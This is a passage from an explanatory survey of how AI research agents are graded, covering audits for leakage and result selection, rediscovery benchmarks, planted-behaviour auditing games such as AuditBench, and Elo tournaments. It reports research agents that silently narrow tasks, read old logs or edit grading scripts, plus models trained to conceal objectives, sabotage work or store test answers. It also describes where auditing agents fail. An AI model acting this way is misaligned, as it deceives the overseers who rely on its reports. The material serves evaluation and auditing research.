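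Validation and test scores usually agree much better than they did in the altered sets, so the effect on a real paper would be smaller. It can still matter when the candidates are close. Suppose ten methods all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the agent tests each on 1,000 examples. Each measured score has a standard deviation of about 1.26 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will average about 1.54 standard deviations too high:

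80% + 1.54 × 1.26 ≈ 81.9%

Rerunning the winning method on the same test set would give the same inflated score. The standard precaution is to choose a method using validation data, run it on the test set once, and report the result whatever it is.

### What auditors could see

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these faults using a short checklist for each. For data leakage, for example, the auditor had to check whether test data had entered training or tuning and whether the system had used that data only once, at the end. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The auditor judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, code and logs.

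| Fault | Accuracy, paper only | Accuracy, all files | Faults caught, all files | False alarms, all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 42.0% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 22.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 29.0% |
| Selection after seeing results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 27.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

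The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper, and was right about three-quarters of the time when it had all the files. This supports the study's recommendation that conferences require code and logs with AI-generated papers. The experiment doesn't show how much the logs would help without the code.

The researchers inserted some of the faults by hand, because leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own projects. To create leakage, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match. An auditor will spot that more easily than an agent gradually tuning its settings to the test data. However, an apparent mistake may have made one task harder. In the study's appendix, the prompt about selecting results ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage.

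### Which events count as good conduct?

Grading conduct means turning such checks into questions about a trajectory. One question that Luo and colleagues did not test is whether the agent tuned the existing method as carefully as its own. A weak baseline makes any new method look better. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark of 25 scientific tasks, measures relative improvement as

Δ% = 100 × (*s* − *b*) / |*b*|

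where *s* is the agent's score, *b* is the baseline and higher scores are better. If the new method scores 84 and a well-tuned baseline scores 83, the improvement is 1.2%. Against a poorly tuned baseline of 78, it is 7.7%. A grader can look for this by counting how many settings the agent tried for each method.

That benchmark largely avoids the problem by giving every agent a standard reproduction of the existing method and withholding the test data. This makes the results easier to trust but also removes two choices that a grader could use to judge an agent. In a more open-ended task, the grader has to find every use of the test data in the logs and check that the agent did not keep adjusting its method afterwards.

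The paper should also account for every run, including the failures. Reporting the best of several attempts is acceptable if readers know about the others. ARIA, a British research funding agency, does this openly in *an ai scientist benchmark*, running each model three times in each simulated world and reporting the best run. For a second benchmark, it makes 50 attempts per configuration to show how much the results vary.

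Agents also need to record changes of plan. Researchers often have good reasons to abandon an experiment, and the agents in the shadow evaluations dropped ideas openly, though too early. The problem arises when an agent answers a smaller question without telling the reader. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon University test of nine AI systems on 15 open scientific problems, apparently those from *Into the Unknown*, in which agents narrowed the task without saying so in 21 cases. A grader can detect this by comparing the original assignment and the agent's early plans with the final paper.

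### Who grades, and how well do graders agree?

A trajectory can be too long for an expert to read in full, so a model usually reviews it first. In the Carnegie Mellon test, GPT-6 Astra checked each of the 135 papers four times and found integrity violations in about 114. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine systems tested, and it produced 11 of the 21 papers without violations. It may well have been the best system, but a different judge would have made that result more convincing.

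According to Inc. Russia, scientists agreed with the judge about the direction of the research in every case and about its quality in roughly two-thirds of cases. Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the graders would have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. In the hidden pitfalls study, half of the projects had each fault, so *p*ₑ is 0.5. The auditor's 74% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.48, compared with 0.03 when it saw only the papers. Two graders who each failed 84% of papers at random would agree nearly as often, about 73% of the time, but their kappa would be close to zero.

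Kappa measures only whether graders agree, and graders can agree on a wrong answer, so someone also has to establish which answers are right. Luo and colleagues labelled their projects by hand but report no figure for agreement on the labels. Leakage that the researchers inserted themselves is hard to dispute, but people might reasonably disagree about whether a benchmark was inappropriate.

### FrontierML and self-chosen metrics

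Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026) is a benchmark that makes the choice of metric part of the task. Agents receive one of 25 open machine learning problems and have 12 hours to work on it in a virtual laboratory with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. One problem is to pretrain a language model without backpropagation, the usual way of working out how to adjust a network's weights. The agents can search papers and datasets and generate synthetic data, but they cannot see the criteria for the final result, so they have to develop their own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them.

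When time runs out, a reserved evaluation tests the agent's model or method. Radar Digital mentions no separate score for the metrics themselves. On that description, a badly chosen metric lowers the agent's score only if it leads to a worse model or method, so an agent with a poor metric could still do well by luck. A direct score for the metric could compare the agent's own estimate of its progress with the reserved result.

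Agents in Bespoke Labs' AutoResearchExam always have a validation score to improve. FrontierML gives its agents no such score, so it is open-ended in the stricter sense, although its final grade is a number.

Of the five models tested, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest normalised average, 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. No model reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any problem. The benchmark's developer, Synthetic Sciences, produced these results and also sells AI research agents. YesPress' *Synthetic Sciences* (2026) describes it as a two-person start-up. The company has released 15 of the problems with complete records of the agents' work, so outsiders can check whether agents with better metrics also got better results.

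### Objections to grading conduct

An agent can conduct its research well and still produce a finding of little value, for example by comparing two settings on a small dataset and reporting every run. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an experiment in which almost 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories published 936 studies in 12 weeks. Two AI judges compared 202 of these with recent human preprints without knowing which were which. The agents' papers scored much higher for experimental rigour, 9.02 against 7.00 out of 10, but slightly lower for novelty and significance. The researchers also found that the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. Model judges are unreliable about novelty, so the exact gaps mean little, but the pattern is a good reason to score conduct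 separately from the value of the findings.

A second objection is that graders may mistake an unusual method for misconduct. An auditor looking for any early use of test data might flag TabPFN, the network in one of the shadow evaluations, because it takes the rows it has to classify as input along with the labelled ones, though it never receives the test labels. False alarms are already common. If the four checks in the hidden pitfalls study made independent errors, a paper with none of the four faults would have a 77% chance of at least one flag. An auditor with that many false alarms can help a human reviewer decide what to check, but it should not reject papers automatically.

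In early runs of its benchmark, ARIA found that agents sometimes read old logs to learn the results of previous attempts. This defeated the purpose of the test, which was to discover the rules through new experiments. But scientists routinely read earlier work, so doing this is misconduct only if the instructions prohibited it.

The most serious objection is that if developers train agents by rewarding good conduct, the agents may learn to produce its outward signs, such as a plan written after the experiments or a long list of limitations. Inc. Russia reports that a related fault was among the most common in the Carnegie Mellon test, where agents documented problems instead of solving them. A checklist that rewards disclosure could make this worse. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods may miss misuse that never appears in the logs.

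Designers can reduce this risk by taking control of the records away from the agent. The environment can save the plan with a timestamp before the first experiment, log every run automatically, and keep the test set on a separate server that accepts one submission. An agent could still explore privately and then submit a plan for something it had already found to work, unless the environment also records everything the agent did before submitting the plan.

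## InnovationEval and the rediscovery of published findings

An agent can conduct its experiments well and still find nothing of value, so graders also need a way to measure what it found. One option is a rediscovery test, in which the designers withhold a recently published result and give the agent roughly the starting point that the human researchers had. The agent decides what to try, and the designers compare its result with the published one.

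If the published result is a method, a program can measure whether the agent's method works as well as the published one. If it is a finding, such as an explanation of why a method works, someone has to judge whether the agent reached the same conclusion.

### InnovationEval

In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, a test of this kind. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, explain that AI systems can already write software for AI research, create datasets and optimise a metric that someone else has defined, but it is less clear whether they can carry out a whole research project. InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a machine learning technique that improves performance as much as one from a recent paper by human researchers.

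In this round, Epoch withheld Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique from January 2026 in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Distillation usually means training one model to imitate another, but in self-distillation the same model is both teacher and student. This can work because a model that sees why its last answer failed can often give a better one, and it can then learn from that better answer.

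Any new technique that matched SDPO's gains would have counted as a success, even if it differed from SDPO. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, although they ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Typical attempts may have done worse. The result also covers only SDPO, and agents might do better or worse at matching a different technique.

Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", which is one reason to measure the improvement directly. Exaggeration in an agent's paper can mislead a model judge or a reviewer, but it does not change how well the agent's technique performs.

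The test is valid only if the agents have never seen the withheld paper. Developers will train future models on text that includes the SDPO paper, so Epoch will need a newer technique to test them fairly. If that technique is easier or harder to match than SDPO, a change in the score between rounds will not show how much the agents have improved.

### The share of the gain recovered

A result like Epoch's 15% is a share of the gain recovered:

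share recovered = (agent − baseline) / (published method − baseline)

Suppose the baseline method has an accuracy of 40%, the published method reaches 60% and the agent's method reaches 47%. The agent has recovered

(47 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 7 / 20 = 35%

of the gain. An agent that only matches the baseline gets 0%, one that matches the published method gets 100%, and one that makes things worse gets a negative share. On this invented scale, Epoch's 15% would correspond to an accuracy of 43%.

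The share of the gain that the agent recovers depends heavily on the baseline. If the designers had set up the existing method carelessly and it scored only 30%, the same agent would have recovered 17/30 of the gain, or about 57%. If they had tuned it well and it scored 45%, the agent would have recovered 2/15, or about 13%. The agent's method performs equally well in all three cases. With the careless baseline, an agent could recover half of the gain without a new idea, just by tuning the old method from 30% to 45%.

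A small gap between the baseline and the published method also makes the share unstable. One point of random variation in the agent's accuracy changes its share by 5 percentage points when the gap is 20 points, and by 25 when the gap is 4 points.

The formula also works when lower numbers are better. The company Prime Intellect used it to score agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The baseline took 3,290 training steps and the human record was 2,600, so a method that took 2,945 would close half of the gap. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, even without internet access. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and every successful ingredient resembled one in the existing literature. An agent can therefore close much of the gap without inventing anything comparable to the human work.

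A high share may also fail to carry over to other models. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a weak model taught a stronger one to judge chat responses. The measure had the same form, with 0 for a student no better than its teacher and 1 for a student that reached its full ability. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working together reached 0.97 on small open models. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4, one of its production models, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

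### ResearchGym

A test with one withheld technique provides little evidence about research in general, so *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) withholds five. This benchmark is separate from the software platform, also called ResearchGym, that runs the tasks in *InnovatorBench*, another test of research agents.

The researchers started with 1,387 papers that major conferences had highlighted in 2025. A language model extracted details such as the hardware each paper needed, automatic filters cut the list to 90, and people chose five from those. The five papers cover splitting materials science text into tokens, matching images with text, explaining predictions about time series, learning new categories without forgetting old ones, and reinforcement learning.

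For each paper, the researchers kept the datasets, existing methods and evaluation scripts but removed the paper's own method from the code and checked that no hints to it remained. They also put the method back temporarily and confirmed that it gave roughly the published scores, so the agents were working toward a reproducible result.

The agent receives the research goal and the baseline scores, and can run the grading script at any time. It works on a single GPU for 12 to 24 hours, with a budget of about $10 to $20 for model calls. Each task has one main sub-task and several others, usually different datasets or settings, for a total of 39 sub-tasks across all tasks. After each run, another agent checks the logs and changed files for cheating, such as edits to the grading script.

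Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 three times on each task. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average and beat the baselines in only one of the 15 runs. That run, on the time series task, beat the baselines by 11.5% and also beat the human authors' method. Performance levelled off after about nine hours. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. Much stronger models have since appeared, and they may fail less often.

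ResearchGym also reports a normalised score, but it is not a share of the gain:

normalised performance = agent's score / published method's score

In the invented example, the agent would get 47/60, or 78%, instead of 35%. An agent that submitted the baseline unchanged would still get 40/60, or 67%. A normalised score of 78% in ResearchGym could therefore represent little progress, and comparing it with Epoch's 15% would be a mistake.

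### FIRE-Bench

Many machine learning papers report how models behave rather than propose a method, so there is no performance gain for an agent to recover. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) tests whether agents can rediscover such findings. Its main set has 30 tasks, each based on a paper about language model behaviour published at a leading conference in 2024 or 2025.

To write the tasks, InnovationEval's designers had GPT-5 Pro break each paper down into a tree, with the paper's broad question at the top, narrower questions below it, and specific experiments at the bottom. They then picked an experiment behind one of the paper's main figures or tables. The agent received the question one level above that experiment, along with the datasets and evaluation criteria, and had to design the experiment itself.

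One task comes from the well-known paper *Lost in the Middle*. The agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long input. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

GPT-5.2 grades the agent's conclusion by splitting it into individual claims and doing the same with the published finding. It then checks which of the agent's claims the published ones support. Precision (*P*) is the share of the agent's claims that match, and recall (*R*) is the share of the published claims that the agent found. The final score is their harmonic mean:

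F₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For example, if an agent makes five claims and three of them match three of the paper's six, its precision is 60%, its recall is 50% and its F₁ is about 55%. People checked the grading on a third of the reference cases, and the automatic grader agreed with them fairly well, with an F₁ of 0.89.

Wang and colleagues ran each agent three times per task, mostly in August 2025.

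| Agent | Model | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands | o4-mini | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 |

The F₁ figures are averages over many runs, so they can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns. Results varied widely between runs of the same task. On a task about models' awareness, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give. Most runs finished within an hour, although the researchers set no time limit.

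The agents did best when the experiment followed naturally from the question. On *Lost in the Middle*, the best score was 91.7. The agents did much worse when they had to design a controlled comparison, as in a task about racial bias in medical predictions. The human researchers had removed every indication of race from patients' notes, added back a single label, and compared the predictions. The agents added labels to notes that still contained clues to the patient's background. Claude Code and OpenHands with GPT-5 both scored zero in all three runs.

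This failure is stronger evidence against the agents than a low average score, because the experiment would be faulty whatever the published paper had found. Wang and colleagues traced most errors to planning and drawing conclusions, and fewer to writing or running code. The agents in the shadow evaluations similarly did good engineering but chose experiments poorly.

Scores were lower still on ten additional tasks about computer vision and neural networks, where all three agents tested averaged below 25. The agents did better on tasks where they could generate their own test images than on tasks that required them to set up an outside dataset, so some of the difficulty was practical.

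### Does rediscovery measure research ability?

The wording of the question reveals part of the answer. An agent asked how accuracy depends on the position of information already knows that position is worth studying. *Lost in the Middle* came from researchers who had to notice this themselves. The designers also choose problems that somebody has solved, whereas researchers often spend months on an idea that fails. A rediscovery test therefore measures how well an agent investigates a promising question, but not whether it can find one.

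Hints can make a large difference to whether models rediscover known algorithms. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in October 2026 on *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, which tested three open models on 20 standard algorithms. One was Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network. The researchers first trained the models to suppress what they knew about each algorithm, then gave them programming problems that required it. Without hints, there were nine algorithms that none of the models could recover. With general advice about the approach, they recovered more.

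In the same study, when the researchers left a model's knowledge intact but stopped it from writing words associated with the algorithm's name, its success rate fell by 19% to 39%. The name seems to have helped the models recall a solution they had already learned. Suppressing knowledge does not guarantee that it is gone, so models that succeeded after suppression may also have relied partly on memory.

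Memory could also inflate FIRE-Bench scores. Wang and colleagues compared tasks from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, and found no consistent advantage for the older ones. On medium-difficulty tasks, OpenHands with GPT-5 scored 44.5 on older papers and 23.1 on newer ones. On hard tasks, it scored 22.6 on older papers and 31.0 on newer ones. These comparisons involve only five to seven papers each, so they could easily miss a moderate effect.

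Wang and colleagues also argue that an agent cannot rely on memory alone because it has to write code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. But the score depends only on the agent's final conclusion. An agent that remembered the answer could run a poor experiment, report that answer and still get full marks. It could also look the paper up, since the researchers did not block access to it, though they inspected the trajectories and saw no agent do so. Unpublished questions, like those in the shadow evaluations, largely avoid both problems.

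A performance gain is harder to fake from memory, because the method has to work. But an agent that remembers the published method could implement it and recover a large share of the gain without inventing anything. Good results in InnovationEval and ResearchGym are therefore convincing evidence of invention only if the model had not seen the paper, though poor results are informative even if it had.

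An agent's result is best judged against what people could do under the same conditions. The published method is a demanding comparison because it comes from a successful project, and nobody counts the human attempts that failed. ResearchGym's five papers were among the most highly rated at their conferences, and an agent had at most a day to match each one. Neither Epoch's 15% nor ResearchGym's one success in 15 shows how an ordinary researcher would have done with the same time and equipment. In Anthropic's experiment, two human researchers reached a share of only 0.23 in seven days, so 0.4 would have been a good result there.

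An agent may also earn no credit for a discovery that differs from the published one. In InnovationEval and ResearchGym, an agent can take any approach that improves the chosen measure, but a method that needs fewer resources or is easier to understand earns no extra credit if it performs no better. FIRE-Bench is stricter, because any claim that does not match the paper lowers precision. If the agent in the earlier example added two true findings that the paper did not contain, its precision would fall from 60% to 43% and its F₁ from 55% to 46%.

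Wang and colleagues sorted the agents' unmatched claims into four groups to check how often FIRE-Bench penalized good but unexpected findings. Only 4.5% to 10.9% of these claims, depending on the agent, were plausible alternatives to the published finding. Most of the rest contradicted the paper or had nothing to do with the question. This suggests that such penalties were rare, although they might be more common for agents with more original ideas.

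The contradictory claims, which make up 42% to 71% of the unmatched ones, are harder to interpret because the classification assumes that the paper is right. An agent that correctly refuted a published finding would count as wrong. Peer review makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, and a finding about older language models may not hold for newer ones. Rerunning the original experiments would catch some of these cases. Reruns are less necessary when designers build the answer into the environment, because they know what the agent should find.

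## Models with planted behaviours as research problems with known answers

A rediscovery test depends on a published finding, which may be wrong and which the agent may have seen before. Designers can avoid both problems by inventing the answer. They train an odd behaviour into a model or build a cause into a dataset, confirm it is there, and ask an agent to find out what is unusual and why. The agent still faces an open question, because it has to decide what to look for and how to test it. The designers can compare its report with the planted answer.

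*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that explained how parts of language models work. Researchers compared its explanations with those of human experts, but the model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the experts' explanations.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In March 2025, Anthropic reported a contest called an auditing game. One group of researchers trained a model to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model. To win, a team had to identify the objective, not just notice odd behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

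People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI investigator that could start each game afresh. It could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which make a network's internal signals readable. The data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning.

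The agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, like the agents in the shadow evaluations. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the rate could have risen without any single investigation being better. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated both rates.

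A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### AuditBench

An agent might do well on one hidden objective because its tools happen to suit it, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third writes code that passes impossible tests by storing the expected answers.

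The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having it. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. This produced four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

To check that the planting had worked, the researchers ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to provoke its planted behaviour, and a model judge scored the responses. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that designers should also check that the altered model is about as capable as the original, since a damaged model reveals little about ordinary ones. Sheshadri and colleagues tested how well three of their models followed instructions, and the models kept an average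 of 95.4% of the original's performance.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After a fixed amount of work in each run, it named ten possible behaviours, and a model judge counted the run as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
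| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model continue a piece of raw text, write the user's next message, or continue an answer whose first words the agent has chosen. These techniques gave no advantage when the agent operated them itself, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. They helped only when a second model generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

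Some agents failed even when a tool gave them strong evidence. For the model that stored test answers, an interpretability tool pointed to competitive programming problems, but agents asked generic coding questions instead of checking for stored answers. Other tools misled them. Steering a model toward honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and agents wasted time investigating these.

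Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents. These models may have reproduced parts of those documents, in which case the agent needed little experimental skill to find the answer.

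### Planted answers in code, data and simulated science

Bugs are a natural choice of planted answer in machine learning code. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), one agent inserts bugs into working code, and the system keeps a bug only if automated checks confirm that it changes the program's performance. Another agent must find and repair the bugs without seeing the original code. A model judge then checks whether the agent fixed the cause of each bug instead of hiding the symptom.

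*Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, a set of 15 artificial datasets with 351 planted effects. Each dataset has 53 to 65 variables and one million to ten million rows. An agent receives only the data and the name of an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves, and must find what affects it. Some variables are decoys that may correlate with a real cause but have no direct effect on the outcome.

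The designers keep the simulation that generated the data, so they can test any claim by intervening in it. For a claim that a variable *T* affects the outcome *Y* under condition *c*, they calculate

effect = E[*Y* | do(*T* = *t*₁), *c*] − E[*Y* | do(*T* = *t*₀), *c*]

where E is an average and "do" means that they set the variable themselves instead of merely observing it. A claim must also state the size of the effect to within 10%. If a long gap since the last purchase really raises the chance of losing a customer by 6 percentage points, the agent has to report between 5.4 and 6.6.

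*DISCOVERYWORLD* (2024) applies the same idea to simulated science. Its 120 tasks are set in a virtual environment, where an agent must form hypotheses, run experiments and act on its conclusions. Human scientists found the challenge tasks difficult but solvable, while agents at the time failed most of them.

NewtonBench, from 2025, alters known laws of physics so that an agent cannot rely on memory. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes its 324 tasks, which cover 12 areas of physics and ask agents to recover a hidden equation by choosing experiments. Graders mainly check whether the submitted equation is equivalent to the hidden one. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) used the benchmark with a second measure that compares predictions *ŷ* with true values *y* on 5,000 inputs:

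RMSLE = √( (1/*N*) Σ [log(*ŷ*ᵢ + 1) − log(*y*ᵢ + 1)]² )

An agent that proposes an exponent of 2.1 when the true one is 2 may predict well and still have the wrong law. Reporting both predictive accuracy and whether the law is correct shows the difference.

### Scoring a list of discoveries

Designers can score such reports using precision and recall, as in FIRE-Bench. Suppose they plant ten facts and an agent makes twenty claims, six of which match different planted facts. Then

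recall = 6 / 10 = 60%

precision = 6 / 20 = 30%

Scoring on recall alone rewards guessing, since an agent could make 200 claims, find all ten facts and score 100%, although only 5% of its claims were right. If only precision counted, a cautious agent could score 100% with a single correct claim and leave nine facts undiscovered. F₁, which combines the two measures, is 40% for the agent with twenty claims, about 10% for the one with 200, and 18% for the one with a single claim.

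HypAgent, a system built by OpenHypBench's designers, had a precision of 0.47, a recall of 0.51 and an F₁ of 0.49 on the benchmark. Claude Code had the next best F₁, 0.35. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some benchmarks measure only recall. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) describes InsightBench, which plants insights in synthetic data and counts how many an agent recovers. AuditBench gives full credit if one of ten guesses is correct, with no penalty for the nine wrong ones. This rule becomes a bigger problem once agents know the published list of 14 behaviours, because an agent that named ten of them at random would succeed 71% of the time, compared with 58% for the best tool.

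Designers can also test for false alarms by including models with nothing planted. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. Bowman classified all five correctly from an auditing agent's reports and transcripts, a result with a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. The agent alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarising thousands of transcripts. The test was fairly easy in one respect, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

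In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026), an agent that repairs vision models left all six fault-free models unedited. With so few models, an agent that wrongly edited 39% of healthy models would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test.

A correct answer may be a lucky guess, so *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for tracing faults in databases, checks both whether the agent named the right cause and whether it inspected the evidence for its answer. Stronger models solved more cases but still gave some correct answers without looking at the necessary evidence.

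### How the strength of the effect sets the difficulty

A strong effect is easy to find because a few experiments are enough to reveal it. Suppose the designers plant an advantage of size Δ in one of two training methods, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an agent needs roughly

*n* ≈ 16 (σ / Δ)²

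runs of each method. An advantage of 2σ takes about 4 runs, while one of 0.5σ takes about 64. If the budget covers only 20 runs of each method, even an excellent researcher will probably miss the smaller effect, and the failure says little about the agent.

A planted behaviour is harder to find when it appears less often. An agent that reads ten responses has an 89% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in 20% of responses, but only a 10% chance if it appears in 1%.

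Tests with strong effects can therefore overstate a system's ability. *Triage-PiEvo* (2026) reports that its system recovered every planted mechanism in 144 trials. Half of the trials involved a sudden step of 2.5 times the study's reference standard deviation, so those trials do not show whether the system could find a subtle effect.

Difficulty also depends on how many places the agent has to search. In OpenHypBench, HypAgent's F₁ fell from 0.61 to 0.45 when the number of variables rose from 50 to 100. In the main test, it missed 172 planted effects, but for 119 of them it had identified a relevant variable and got the form or size of the effect wrong.

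### Are planted effects like natural ones?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise during ordinary training, because designers usually add them through brief training on one narrow subject. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. They planted each behaviour using seven training methods, which they adjusted so that it appeared about equally often in nearly all versions of the model. Interpretability tools still found it much more easily in some versions than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how natural behaviours arise.

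The study used small models with about a billion parameters and tested interpretability tools instead of full investigations by agents. It still gives good reason to doubt that a success rate on planted behaviours would carry over to natural ones. Anthropic acknowledges the same limitation. Its third agent also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, but the number it missed is unknown.

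Planted faults can also leave accidental clues. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) uses 5,542 records of training runs with faults inserted into 38 programs, and warns that a classifier can learn to recognise the program instead of the fault. Designers can check for this by testing the classifier on programs not in its training data.

As in FIRE-Bench, a true discovery may also count as an error because the designers did not expect it. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's reply. An agent that reported this fault would have earned no credit for it. The researchers traced the fault to a mistake in the training data, corrected it and repeated the experiments.

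OpenHypBench avoids this by giving precision credit for any claim that its simulation supports, whether or not the designers planted it. Designers who work with real models have no such simulation, but they can check unexpected claims by running further tests on the model.

Planted answers are least useful for measuring the significance of what an agent finds. AuditBench gives the same credit for finding flattery as for finding a secret political loyalty. Like a rediscovery test, it also gives the agent a question that is known to have an answer.

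## The AI co-scientist and ranking research by tournament

Graders often have no planted or published answer to check an agent's work against, but they can compare one piece of work with another. In a tournament, a judge repeatedly picks the better of two ideas or papers, and a formula turns the wins and losses into a ranking. Google's AI co-scientist uses a tournament to choose among its own hypotheses, and researchers in economics have used tournaments to compare AI-written papers with human ones.

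### Why compare instead of score?

To give a paper 7 out of 10, a judge needs a stable idea of what a 7 means. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) notes that even trained people use a scale differently from each other, and that the same person may use it differently on another day. Comparisons avoid this problem. A strict reviewer might give two papers 3 and 4 while a generous one gives them 7 and 8, but both would pick the second paper.

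Language models also have trouble using rating scales. One of MLR-Bench's judges gave every proposal by one model the same overall score, which made it impossible to rank them. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested direct scoring and comparison on a different task, judging people's emotional responses to news items. A scale built from five models' comparisons agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores from two of those models. Part of that gain may come from using more judges.

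The drawback is the number of comparisons. Twenty papers need only 20 ratings, but they form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and comparing many of those pairs, such as the two worst papers, reveals little. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) therefore recommends using ratings to sort the entries roughly and comparisons to separate the best ones. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) also finds comparisons most useful once the leading contenders are known.

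### How an Elo rating changes

The Elo system comes from chess. It first uses the two current ratings, *R*_A and *R*_B, to calculate how likely A is to win:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes in proportion to how surprising the result was:

new *R*_A = *R*_A + *K*(*S*_A − E_A)

Here *S*_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is the step size, which limits how far one match can move a rating. Suppose two hypotheses are both rated 1200 and *K* is 32. Each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner moves to 1200 + 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 1216 and the loser to 1184.

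An expected result changes the ratings less than an upset does. A hypothesis rated 1400 has an expected score of about 0.76 against one rated 1200, so it gains only about 8 points if it wins but drops about 24 if it loses.

### The tournament inside the AI co-scientist

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025, and *Nature* published the research in May 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026). The system proposes hypotheses and experiments, and people do the laboratory work. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents, each with its own job, based on Gemini 2.0 models.

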